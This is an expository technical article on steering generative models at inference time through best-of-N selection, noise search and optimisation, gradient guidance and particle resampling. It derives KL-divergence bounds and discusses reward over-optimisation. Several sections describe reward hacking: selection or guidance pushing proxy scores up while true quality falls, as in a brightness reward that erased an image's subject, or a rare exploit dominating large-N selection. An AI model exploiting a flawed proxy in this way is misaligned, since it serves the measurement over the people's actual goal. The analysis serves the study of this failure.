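# Best-of-N selection, noise search and gradient guidance as ways of imposing an objective on a generative model

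## What it means to impose an objective on a generator

A generative model is a neural network that produces new examples resembling its training data, such as passages of text, images, protein sequences or planned movements for a robot. Training gives the network a probability distribution over possible outputs, and running it draws a sample from that distribution. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes training as shrinking some measure of the gap between the model's distribution and the unknown distribution behind the data. The base distribution is the distribution of outputs that the trained model produces without intervention.

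The base distribution reflects what was common in the training data, which may not be what a user wants. Someone who asks for a picture usually prefers a striking one to a typical one, and a chemist wants a molecule that binds to a particular protein, not just a plausible one. Further training can adapt the model to an objective, but each new objective requires another round. Best-of-N selection, noise search, noise optimisation, gradient guidance and particle resampling instead leave the model's weights unchanged and use extra computation during generation. They act at different points in the sampling process, so this section describes that process first.

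### How a generator draws a sample

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities and appends it, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Running the model twice on one prompt gives two independent draws from the same base distribution.

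An image diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. In training, one takes an image x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

When αₜ is near 1 the image is almost intact, and when it is near 0 almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives xₜ and learns to estimate the noise in it. Generation runs the other way, from noise to image. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote the update in a form that shows its parts:

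1. Draw an initial noise vector from a Gaussian distribution. This is the first noisy image.
2. Run the network on the current noisy image xₜ to get a noise estimate, ε̂.
3. Remove that noise and rescale, which gives a guess at the finished image: x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ.
4. Mix the guess with somewhat less noise than before: xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε̂ + σₜ · (fresh Gaussian noise).
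5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

The sampler puts noise back after removing it because the guess x̂₀ approximates the average of all the images that could have produced xₜ, and early on that average is blurry. Each pass determines a little more of the image. Each pass also requires one run of the network, so compute is usually measured by the number of function evaluations, or NFE. Early diffusion models needed about a thousand evaluations; Song, Meng and Ermon's sampler cut the time by a factor of 10 to 50.

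The noise estimate ε̂ is a rescaled version of the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. The score points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise relative to the density. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the score is −(x − m)/s², so a point three units above the mean of a Gaussian with s = 1 has a score of −3, which points back towards the mean. For a diffusion model, the score at xₜ is −ε̂/√(1 − αₜ). Denoising therefore amounts to moving towards higher probability density. A reward's gradient is also a direction in image space, so gradient guidance can add it to the score.

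The value of σₜ in step 4 matters for everything that follows. For example, if a single pixel has xₜ = 1, a noise estimate of 0.6, αₜ = 0.64 and αₜ₋₁ = 0.9216, its estimated clean value is (1 − 0.36)/0.8 = 0.8. With σₜ = 0, the next value is 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.936 on every run. With the σₜ of the original diffusion sampler, the next value is about 0.83 plus a random draw with a standard deviation of about 0.26.

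A sampler with σₜ = 0 throughout is deterministic, so the initial noise fixes the image completely. A sampler with σₜ above zero adds fresh noise at each step, so the same starting point can lead to many images. Both kinds still draw from the same distribution. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) derives, for the noisy process, a deterministic one with the same distribution of images at every noise level. This deterministic process both removes the added noise and halves the score term. The match is exact for a perfect score and infinitely small steps, and approximate in practice.

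### Rewards, and what can go wrong with them

A reward is a function that takes a finished sample and returns a number. It may be a network trained on people's preferences between images, a classifier's log-probability that a picture shows a dog, or a physics program that estimates how tightly a molecule binds. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this function a verifier; others call it a scorer or a reward model.

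The proxy reward is the function that the computer evaluates and optimises, and it is seldom the same as the true reward, the quality it is meant to measure. Reward exploitation occurs when the proxy reward rises but the true reward stays the same or falls. For example, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, steered FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, with a reward equal to the brightness inside a circle at the top right of the image minus the brightness elsewhere. Ordinary gradient guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder the picture was supposed to show.

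Definitions of reward hacking vary. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe it as over-optimising the reward at the cost of fidelity to the learned distribution. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, use the term for high-reward samples that lie outside what the base model would produce. Both definitions concern distance from the base distribution, which is not the same as quality. An image can be better because it is very unlike the model's usual output, and an ordinary-looking answer from a language model can score highly because of a flaw in the scorer. Distance is a warning sign, and it has a clean mathematical definition. The true reward usually has none, so experimenters rely on human ratings or on a held-out reward, which they did not use in the optimisation.

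The standard measure of distance is the KL divergence. For a new distribution q and a base distribution p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = the average, over samples x from q, of log( q(x) / p(x) )

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Suppose the base model draws a cat in one picture out of a hundred, and some procedure discards all the pictures without cats. Each cat picture is now a hundred times as likely as before, so the divergence is log 100, about 4.6 nats. If q produces anything that p could never produce, the divergence is infinite. The order of the two distributions matters. Maximum-likelihood training minimises a divergence with the data's distribution first, which, as Lai and colleagues explain, penalises a model for missing any part of the data.

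### The best trade of reward against divergence

Someone who wants high reward without straying far from the base distribution p can look for the distribution q that maximises

expected reward under q − KL(q ‖ p)/λ

where λ is a positive number that sets how much divergence a unit of reward is worth. The answer is the reward-tilted distribution,

π(x) = p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) / Z

in which Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes two lines. With E for the average over samples from q,

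E[r] − KL(q ‖ p)/λ = −(1/λ) · E[ log( q / (p · exp(λr)) ) ]

= (1/λ) · log Z − (1/λ) · KL(q ‖ π)

The term with Z does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at q = π.

If the base model produces composition A for 90% of its images and composition B for 10%, and B's reward is higher by 2, tilting multiplies the odds of B by exp(2λ). At λ = 1, the share of B rises to 45% and the KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.41 nats. At λ = 2, the share is 86% and the divergence is 1.58 nats. As λ goes to zero, the base distribution returns, and as λ grows, the samples concentrate on the highest-reward outputs that the base model can produce. Within each composition, images with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies.

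The derivation shows that no other distribution can earn more expected reward than π at the same KL divergence, since it would then score higher on the objective. We can therefore compare the reward any method gains at a given divergence with the best possible. Most of the literature also uses π as its target. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, present the methods in their tutorial as different approximations to sampling from π. If the reward is the log-probability of a label and λ = 1, π is by Bayes' rule the base distribution conditioned on that label. For language models, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, note that reinforcement learning from human feedback optimises the same objective. They also prove that if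 the reward is bounded, a softened best-of-N, which chooses among N answers at random with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · reward), tends to π as N grows.

Not every method targets π. Ordinary best-of-N keeps only the highest-reward sample, though its KL divergence from the base model grows no faster than the logarithm of N, and noise optimisation maximises the reward of a single sample. Comparing these methods with π is still informative, but π is an imperfect standard. It is defined by the proxy reward, so a perfect sampler for π would reproduce the proxy's flaws, and more strongly at larger λ. It is also hard to sample from. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact tilting of a diffusion model is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards.

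### Two questions that sort the methods

Researchers group these methods in several ways. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) separates selection from guidance, and *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) separates methods that need derivatives from those that do not. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) divides them into methods that alter the denoising path, methods that use gradients, and methods that search over the initial noise. The last two groups overlap because the gradient methods it lists also change the noise. Classifying methods separately by what information about the reward they use and by where in the sampling process they act removes this overlap.

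| Where the method acts | Uses reward values only | Uses reward gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Finished samples | Best-of-N | – |
| Initial noise | Noise search | Noise optimisation |
| Intermediate steps | Particle resampling | Gradient guidance |

Best-of-N draws N independent samples and returns the one with the highest reward. It needs no access to the generator's internals, so it works equally well for text and images. The cell beside it is empty because adjusting the pixels of a finished image along the reward's gradient would no longer involve the generator, and nothing would keep the result looking like an image.

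Noise search relies on the deterministic sampler, which maps each initial noise to one image, so choosing the noise chooses the image. Its simplest form, which Ma and colleagues call random search, is the same as best-of-N. It becomes a different method when it uses earlier rewards to choose which noise to try next, for instance by making small changes to the best noise so far. Noise optimisation uses gradients instead of these trials. It treats the whole sampler as one function from noise to image, computes how the reward would change with each component of the noise, and adjusts the noise in the direction that increases the reward. Tang and colleagues also do this for samplers that add fresh noise during generation, by optimising every noise vector the sampler uses.

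Methods that act at intermediate steps must forecast the reward, because the reward applies only to finished samples, not half-denoised images. Uehara and colleagues define the ideal forecast for xₜ as (1/λ) times the logarithm of the average of exp(λ · reward) over all the ways the base model might finish from xₜ. Reweighting every sampling step by the exponential of λ times this forecast yields exactly π. Nobody can compute the forecast exactly for a realistic model, so the usual shortcut is to score the guess x̂₀ from step 3. Gradient guidance adds the gradient of the forecast to each denoising step. Jeon and Kim (2026) point out in *RadAG* that the common form of this method propagates derivatives back through the entire network at every step.

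Particle resampling uses only the forecast's value. It runs several samples in parallel, copies those with good prospects and drops the others. It requires fresh noise, since two copies of a sample would stay identical to the end under a deterministic sampler. Ye and colleagues count this as an obstacle for newer flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models and whose standard samplers are deterministic. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) explains that flow models also have an equivalent noisy sampler, so the obstacle is a practical one.

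Only the methods in the right-hand column of the table need a differentiable reward. Many image rewards qualify because they are neural networks. Docking simulations and rewards that rely on molecular fingerprints are not differentiable, and a yes-or-no reward has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its gradient gives no guidance. To get around this, Tang and colleagues estimate the gradient from reward values at nearby points, and Uehara and colleagues suggest guiding with a rough differentiable substitute while particle resampling corrects the result with the exact reward.

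## How far best-of-N moves the output from the base distribution

Best-of-N uses only a ranking of finished samples, so we can calculate its effect on the output distribution exactly without knowing anything about the generator. The calculation holds even if the reward measures the wrong thing.

### The distribution of the winning sample

Let u(x) be the quantile of an output x, the share of the base model's outputs that have a lower reward. If the reward varies continuously, without ties, the quantile of a single base sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N samples has a quantile below u only if all N samples do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating this gives the density of the best sample's quantile, N·u^(N−1).

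Selection depends on nothing except the reward, so outputs with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. The new distribution q therefore differs from the base distribution p by a factor that depends only on the quantile:

q(x) / p(x) = N · u(x)^(N−1)

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log( N·u^(N−1) ) du

= log N + (N − 1) · ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log u du

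= log N − (N − 1)/N

The integral in the second line equals −1/N, as the substitution v = u^N shows.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | The same in bits | log₂ N | Share of base outputs that become more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.02 | 3.32 | 23% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 5.22 | 6.64 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 11.85 | 13.29 | 0.09% |

Selection can add at most log₂ N bits of information to the output, because that is how many bits it takes to identify one of N candidates. The actual amount is lower by up to 1.44 bits, because selection multiplies an output's probability by the full N only for the best possible output, and most winners rank a little below that.

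For any rule that returns one of N independent draws, q(x) is at most N·p(x). The rule can return x only if x is among the draws, and the probability of that is at most N·p(x). The KL divergence is therefore at most log N.

The same density also gives the win rate, the probability that the best-of-N output has a higher reward than one fresh sample from the base model. This is the winner's average quantile, ∫₀¹ u · N·u^(N−1) du = N/(N+1). The same result follows from symmetry, because each of N+1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best and N of them belong to best-of-N. The win rate is 91% at N = 10 and 99% at N = 100. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 adds less than one percentage point to the win rate and raises the KL divergence from the base model by another 4.6 nats.

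### Why the formula is only an upper bound for text

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that log N − (N − 1)/N is an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-N in language models, and that the true value can be far below it. Researchers had used the formula for years as the exact divergence, but it is not exact for language models because their outputs are discrete and some can be quite probable.

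Their example is a fair coin with a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Best-of-N returns tails only if all N flips are tails, which has probability 2^(−N). The divergence from the fair coin is then

KL = log 2 − h(2^(−N)), where h(t) = −t·log t − (1 − t)·log(1 − t)

At N = 10, the true divergence is 0.685 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. At N = 10,000, the values are 0.693 and 8.21. Once one flip has come up heads, further flips change nothing, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2.

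The general proof follows the same idea. If we order the outputs by reward along the quantile scale, each occupies a stretch from a to b whose length is its base probability. Best-of-N returns that output with probability b^N − a^N, so its ratio q/p is the average of N·u^(N−1) over the stretch. Because t·log t is convex, applying it to this average gives at most the average of t·log t over the stretch, with t = N·u^(N−1). Weighting each stretch by its length and summing gives a divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N.

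Beirami and colleagues also show that the gap is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two independent draws from the base model are identical. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is accurate when N²δ is much less than 1. For N = 100, the bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if the probability of two identical draws is under about one in two million. Long, open-ended answers can easily meet this condition, but short factual answers do not. Once N times the probability of the best output is well above 1, the gap grows without limit as N increases.

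These results assume that no two outputs have the same reward. Ties have much the same effect as repeated outputs. Suppose the model from the previous section draws a cat in one picture out of a hundred, and the reward is 1 for a cat and 0 otherwise. Although no two pictures are identical, best-of-1,000 moves the distribution by only 4.6 nats, the same as keeping only the cat pictures, whereas the formula gives 5.9.

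To estimate the divergence in practice, Beirami and colleagues use the base probability ε of the answer that best-of-N returned, which a language model can report:

estimate = (1 − ε)^N · [ log N + (N − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N ] + [ 1 − (1 − ε)^N ] · log( [ 1 − (1 − ε)^N ] / ε )

The expression treats the returned answer as the best possible one, occupying the top stretch of length ε, and treats everything below it as continuous. When Nε is tiny it reduces to the usual formula, and when Nε is large it approaches log(1/ε). For ten coin flips it gives 0.687, close to the true 0.685. Tens of thousands of random trials suggest that its average never falls below the true divergence, though the paper gives no proof. A single estimate can be badly off when a rare, excellent answer appears in some batches and not in others. The expression also misses the effect of tied rewards, since each cat picture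 has a negligible probability.

The correction matters for real models. Beirami and colleagues tested hand-picked prompts on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model from Google, rewarding either the answer's log-probability or its brevity. For "What is the capital of France?", the usual formula already overestimated the divergence at about N = 20. Earlier plots of reward against divergence that relied on the formula therefore placed best-of-N too far from the base model and made it look less efficient than it was.

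Discrete outputs also lower the win rate, because a tie counts as half a win. N/(N+1) is then an upper bound, and for the coin the win rate approaches 0.75 as N grows. The bound exceeds the true win rate by at most (N − 1)δ/2, so it is accurate when Nδ is small, whereas the KL formula requires N²δ to be small.

### Other measures of distance

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the KL bound without assuming a finite set of outputs. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which states that passing two random variables through the same function, even a random one, cannot increase the divergence between their distributions. Drawing a quantile at random and then an output with the corresponding reward produces a base sample. Starting from the largest of N random quantiles instead produces a best-of-N sample. The divergence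 between the outputs therefore cannot exceed the divergence between the quantiles, which is log N − (N − 1)/N. The argument covers continuous generators such as diffusion models, and it also applies to the choice of their initial noise.

The inequality holds for many measures of distance, so the same argument bounds them all.

| Measure | Bound | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q ‖ p) | log N − (N − 1)/N | 1.40 | 3.62 |
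| KL(p ‖ q), the reverse order | N − 1 − log N | 6.70 | 94.4 |
| Total variation | N^(−1/(N−1)) − N^(−N/(N−1)) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Chi-squared | (N − 1)²/(2N − 1) | 4.26 | 49.3 |
| Hellinger | 2(√N − 1)²/(N + 1) | 0.85 | 1.60 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and is at most 1. Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergences, a family indexed by an order α that includes the KL divergence at α = 1. The bound for order α is log( N^α / (α(N − 1) + 1) ) / (α − 1), which rises towards log N as α grows.

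The two KL divergences grow at very different rates as N increases. In the usual order, the divergence grows with the logarithm of N, because best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as the base model does. In the reverse order it grows almost in proportion to N, because best-of-N almost never produces most of what the base model does. At N = 100, an output of median reward becomes about 10^28 times rarer. If the base model draws composition A for 90% of its images and the slightly better composition B for 10%, best-of-100 returns A about once in 38,000 attempts. The KL divergence in the usual order can therefore be small even when the loss of variety is severe.

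### Comparison with the reward-tilted distribution

The reward-tilted distribution π has the highest expected reward possible at a given KL divergence from the base distribution, so it is a benchmark for best-of-N. A one-dimensional example allows an exact comparison. Let the base distribution be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the reward be r(x) = x. Multiplying the base density by exp(λx) and normalising gives a Gaussian with mean λ and the same standard deviation. Its KL divergence from the base is λ²/2.

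Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.62 nats from the base distribution. A tilt with the same divergence has λ = √(2 × 3.62) = 2.69, which is also its mean reward. The largest of 100 standard Gaussian draws averages about 2.51, so best-of-100 gets 93% of the gain possible at that divergence.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Mean reward, best-of-N | Mean reward, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
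| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

No other method could do better than the last column. Mroueh shows that if the reward's tails under the base model are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the gain in expected reward is at most √(2σ² · KL). The tilt reaches this bound exactly in the Gaussian example. With heavier tails the bound is higher, because the base model produces outputs with exceptionally high reward more often.

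The means are close, but the distributions have different shapes. Tilting shifts the whole bell curve to the right, and 90% of samples fall between 1.0 and 4.3. Best-of-100 also narrows the curve, and 90% of samples fall between 1.9 and 3.3. It gives fewer mediocre samples than tilting and far fewer exceptional ones. About 9.5% of tilted samples exceed 4, compared with only 0.3% of best-of-100 samples. This is because the base model exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 draws, and selection can multiply that frequency by at most 100.

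One can put a number on the distance between the two distributions. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that when a distribution q and the tilt π are equally far from the base,

KL(q ‖ π) = λ · (expected reward under π − expected reward under q)

So unless λ is large, a method that nearly matches the tilt's reward at the same divergence must be close to the tilt. For best-of-100 in the Gaussian example, λ is 2.69 and the reward gap is 0.18, so the distance from the tilt is their product, about 0.49 nats.

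### When best-of-N is close to optimal

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, so replacing the reward by any increasing function of it leaves the selected sample unchanged but changes the tilt. Best-of-N is exactly the tilt when the reward is the logarithm of the quantile u and λ = N − 1. The tilt then multiplies the base distribution by exp((N − 1)·log u) = u^(N−1), which after normalisation matches the formula for q/p. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024) describe best-of-N as giving essentially the distribution that reinforcement learning from human feedback would learn after a particular increasing transformation of the reward.

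*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) determines exactly when best-of-N matches the tilt without transforming the reward. For continuous rewards, the two are equal if and only if the probability of a reward below l is exp(λ(l − b)/(N − 1)) for every l up to a maximum b. This means that rewards are concentrated near the maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. For the discrete counterpart with d equally likely outputs, the match is approximate, and the divergence between the two distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/d². With N = 10 and d = 100, the divergence is about 0.00002 nats.

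For most rewards, best-of-N only approximately matches the optimal tilted distribution, and how closely depends on what one wants to maximise. It is almost optimal for win rate. The win rate against the base distribution is the average quantile of the output's reward, so the distribution with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence is the base distribution tilted with the quantile as the reward. With continuous rewards, best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.40 nats from the base distribution and wins 90.91% of the time, compared with 90.95% for the optimal distribution at the same divergence.

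If the size of the reward matters, best-of-N can do much worse than the tilt. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, which have probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 has an expected reward of 0.42 and a divergence of 1.23 nats. At the same divergence, the tilt has an expected reward of 0.53. Most of the difference comes from the middle output, whose reward is not much better than the worst. Best-of-10 raises the middle output's frequency from 20% to 54% because that output outranks the most common one, while the tilt lowers it to 13%. In this example, best-of-N comes close to the optimal curve only at about N = 50, when the best output dominates.

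Yang and colleagues show that best-of-N and the tilt become equivalent as the sequence grows if the language model picks each token independently, the reward is a sum over tokens, and N = exp(Δ), where Δ is the divergence budget in nats. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to tokens that depend on a limited stretch of preceding text. Real rewards are seldom sums over tokens, and the required N grows exponentially with the budget. At 0.1 nats per token, an answer of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 samples, and an answer of 1,000 tokens needs about 10^43.

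The extended result concerns divergence per token, so the total can still grow. In the Gaussian example, the distance between best-of-N and the tilt rises from 0.04 nats at N = 2 to 0.81 at N = 10,000, but falls from 18% to 10% of the divergence from the base. Mroueh gives a bound for finite N when the reward lies between −M and M, but it contains a factor of exp(2Mλ), and λ has to rise with N to keep the two divergences matched. For a reward spread evenly between −1 and 1, λ is about 136 at N = 100, which makes the bound far too large to be useful.

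### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N picks among the N samples with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · reward), so the size of the rewards matters as well as their order. At λ = 0 it picks uniformly at random and reproduces the base distribution. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Jiao and colleagues point out that it also works for diffusion models.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* establishes how quickly the result approaches the tilt as N increases at a fixed λ:

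KL(π ‖ soft best-of-N) ≤ log(1 + C²/N)

Here C is the standard deviation of exp(λ · reward) under the base model, divided by its mean. The divergence thus falls in proportion to 1/N, and the paper proves that no faster rate is possible in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, N = (e^λ − 1)/(4ε) samples are enough to bring the divergence below ε. For ε = 0.1 nats, this is about 370 samples when λ = 5 and about 55,000 when λ = 10.

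So soft best-of-N can follow the optimal curve, but it needs many samples to go far along it. For the tilt that matched best-of-100 in the Gaussian example, the bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats with about 13,000 samples, and any selection rule needs at least 3,000 to exceed 4 as often as the tilt does. Drawing from the optimal distribution therefore takes many more samples than moving the same distance from the base with ordinary best-of-N.

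The parameter λ also limits the divergence. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of soft best-of-N from the base is at most log( N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−λ)) ). For N = 100 and λ = 2, this bound is 1.94 nats. The bound never exceeds λ, however large N becomes, so adding samples cannot move the output arbitrarily far from the base, which is useful when the reward is flawed.

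### What each nat costs

For large N, the KL divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, so N is roughly e^(KL + 1). Each additional nat therefore requires about e (2.7) times as many samples. Starting from 100 samples, adding one nat requires a total of about 274, and adding two requires about 745. The reward grows even more slowly than the divergence. In the Gaussian example, the mean reward rises from 0 with one sample to 2.51 with 100 and only 3.85 with 10,000.

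The expected number of draws also grows exponentially with the KL divergence if, instead of fixing N, one keeps drawing until a sample's reward reaches a set threshold. If a base sample passes with probability w, the expected number of draws is 1/w, and Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence is log(1/w), so the expected number of draws is exactly e^KL. This method gets more reward than best-of-N from a given amount of computation, but less from a given divergence. In the Gaussian example, a threshold that takes 100 draws on average gives a mean reward of 2.67 at a divergence of 4.61 nats, while best-of-100 gives 2.51 at 3.62 nats. Lowering the threshold to match best-of-100's divergence reduces the mean reward to 2.31 and the average number of draws to 37.

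Moving the output a given distance from the base distribution takes far less computation if selection takes place during generation. Blockwise best-of-N draws N continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that its KL divergence from the base model is at most the expected number of blocks times (log N − (N − 1)/N). An answer of 256 tokens in blocks of 32 has eight blocks, so with N = 10 the divergence is at most 11.2 nats. The model generates as many tokens as it would for ten complete answers. Ordinary best-of-N would need about 200,000 complete answers to reach a divergence of 11.2 nats.

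Selecting at each position can take far fewer samples than selecting whole sequences. Suppose the reward is the share of heads in a sequence of 100 coin flips. Flipping twice for each position and keeping the better result takes 200 flips and gives 75% heads on average. If each position is flipped only once, a sequence contains at least 75 heads only about once in 3.5 million attempts. Selecting whole sequences discards the good flips in sequences that are otherwise poor, and the number of attempts needed to reach 75% heads grows exponentially with length.

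The coin example suits blockwise selection because each flip contributes separately to the reward, so a choice at one position never reduces the reward available at another. For a half-written proof or story, blockwise selection has to rely on a forecast of the final reward. If the forecast is poor, selection can move the output further from the base distribution towards openings that look promising but end badly.

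## What best-of-N does when the reward is flawed

Whether the winning sample is any good depends on the quality of the highest-scoring outputs, and a few bad ones among them are enough to spoil the result. We cannot tell from the distribution of the winning sample whether it is good.

### A rare exploit

Suppose that one base sample in a thousand gets the top proxy score but has no true value. Best-of-N returns such a sample whenever at least one appears among the N draws. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 1% at N = 10, 63% at N = 1,000 and 99% at N = 5,000.

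Suppose also that the proxy is perfect for all other outputs, whose true rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. If no exploit turns up, the winner is the best of N ordinary samples, which has an average true reward of N/(N + 1). The expected true reward is therefore

0.999^N · N/(N + 1)

| N | Chance of returning an exploit | Mean true reward if no exploit appears | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
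| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The true reward rises and then falls because the benefit of one more sample shrinks roughly as 1/N², while the added risk of drawing an exploit stays close to 0.001. The two are equal at about N = 31. For a small exploit rate δ, the best N is about 1/√δ, so if one output in a million is an exploit, the true reward starts to fall at about N = 1,000.

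The decline starts while exploits are still uncommon. At N = 31, someone who inspects ten outputs will probably see no exploits. The decline doesn't show in the proxy score either, because that score keeps rising with N. The same arithmetic applies when an image scorer is used to choose the initial noise of a diffusion model.

### The over-optimisation curves

Observing this in a real language model requires the true reward of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against each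 proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The best-of-N curve equals α·√KL − β·KL, where the constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first term has the same square-root shape as the largest gain possible with an accurate reward and Gaussian tails, and the second is a loss proportional to the divergence. If d = √KL, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. This formula probably fails near d = 0, where its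 slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still fitted when they tested it up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

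With reinforcement learning, the true score peaks and then falls at a far higher KL divergence from the base model than with best-of-N. Best-of-N changes only how often the base model's outputs appear, according to their proxy scores, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself over many steps, and some of those changes have nothing to do with the reward. For example, if training makes the model prefer one of two equally good phrasings, the divergence rises but neither the proxy score nor the true score changes. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised a reward.

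When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. This is because, for any method that reweights outputs by proxy score alone, the expected gold score is an average of the mean gold score at each proxy score, and those means depend only on the base model and the proxy. Best-of-N is such a method, but reinforcement learning is only roughly one, since it can also favour some outputs over others with the same proxy score. The match in the experiment was also rough, as reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

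Random noise in the proxy does not by itself explain the decline. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise, both with mean zero, the mean gold score at proxy score s is

s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

A fixed share of the selection pressure is then wasted on noise, but the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

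Larger proxies and more training data improved the gold score. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The main weakness of the design is that the gold reward is itself a reward model, so it and the proxies may share flaws that a human rater would notice.

### How far the training data lets selection go

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

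They model the gold rewards of all possible answers as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest. If a given prompt makes a share p of all answers relevant, the data can help to choose among only about 2pM of them. The expected maximum of that many Gaussian draws limits the gain, and so does the KL budget:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

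Divergence beyond about log(pM) nats cannot raise this limit, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Since the divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, ten times as much data would justify about ten times as many samples under this upper bound. The procedure used to show that such gains are achievable has log(p·√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM), which supports only about three times as many.

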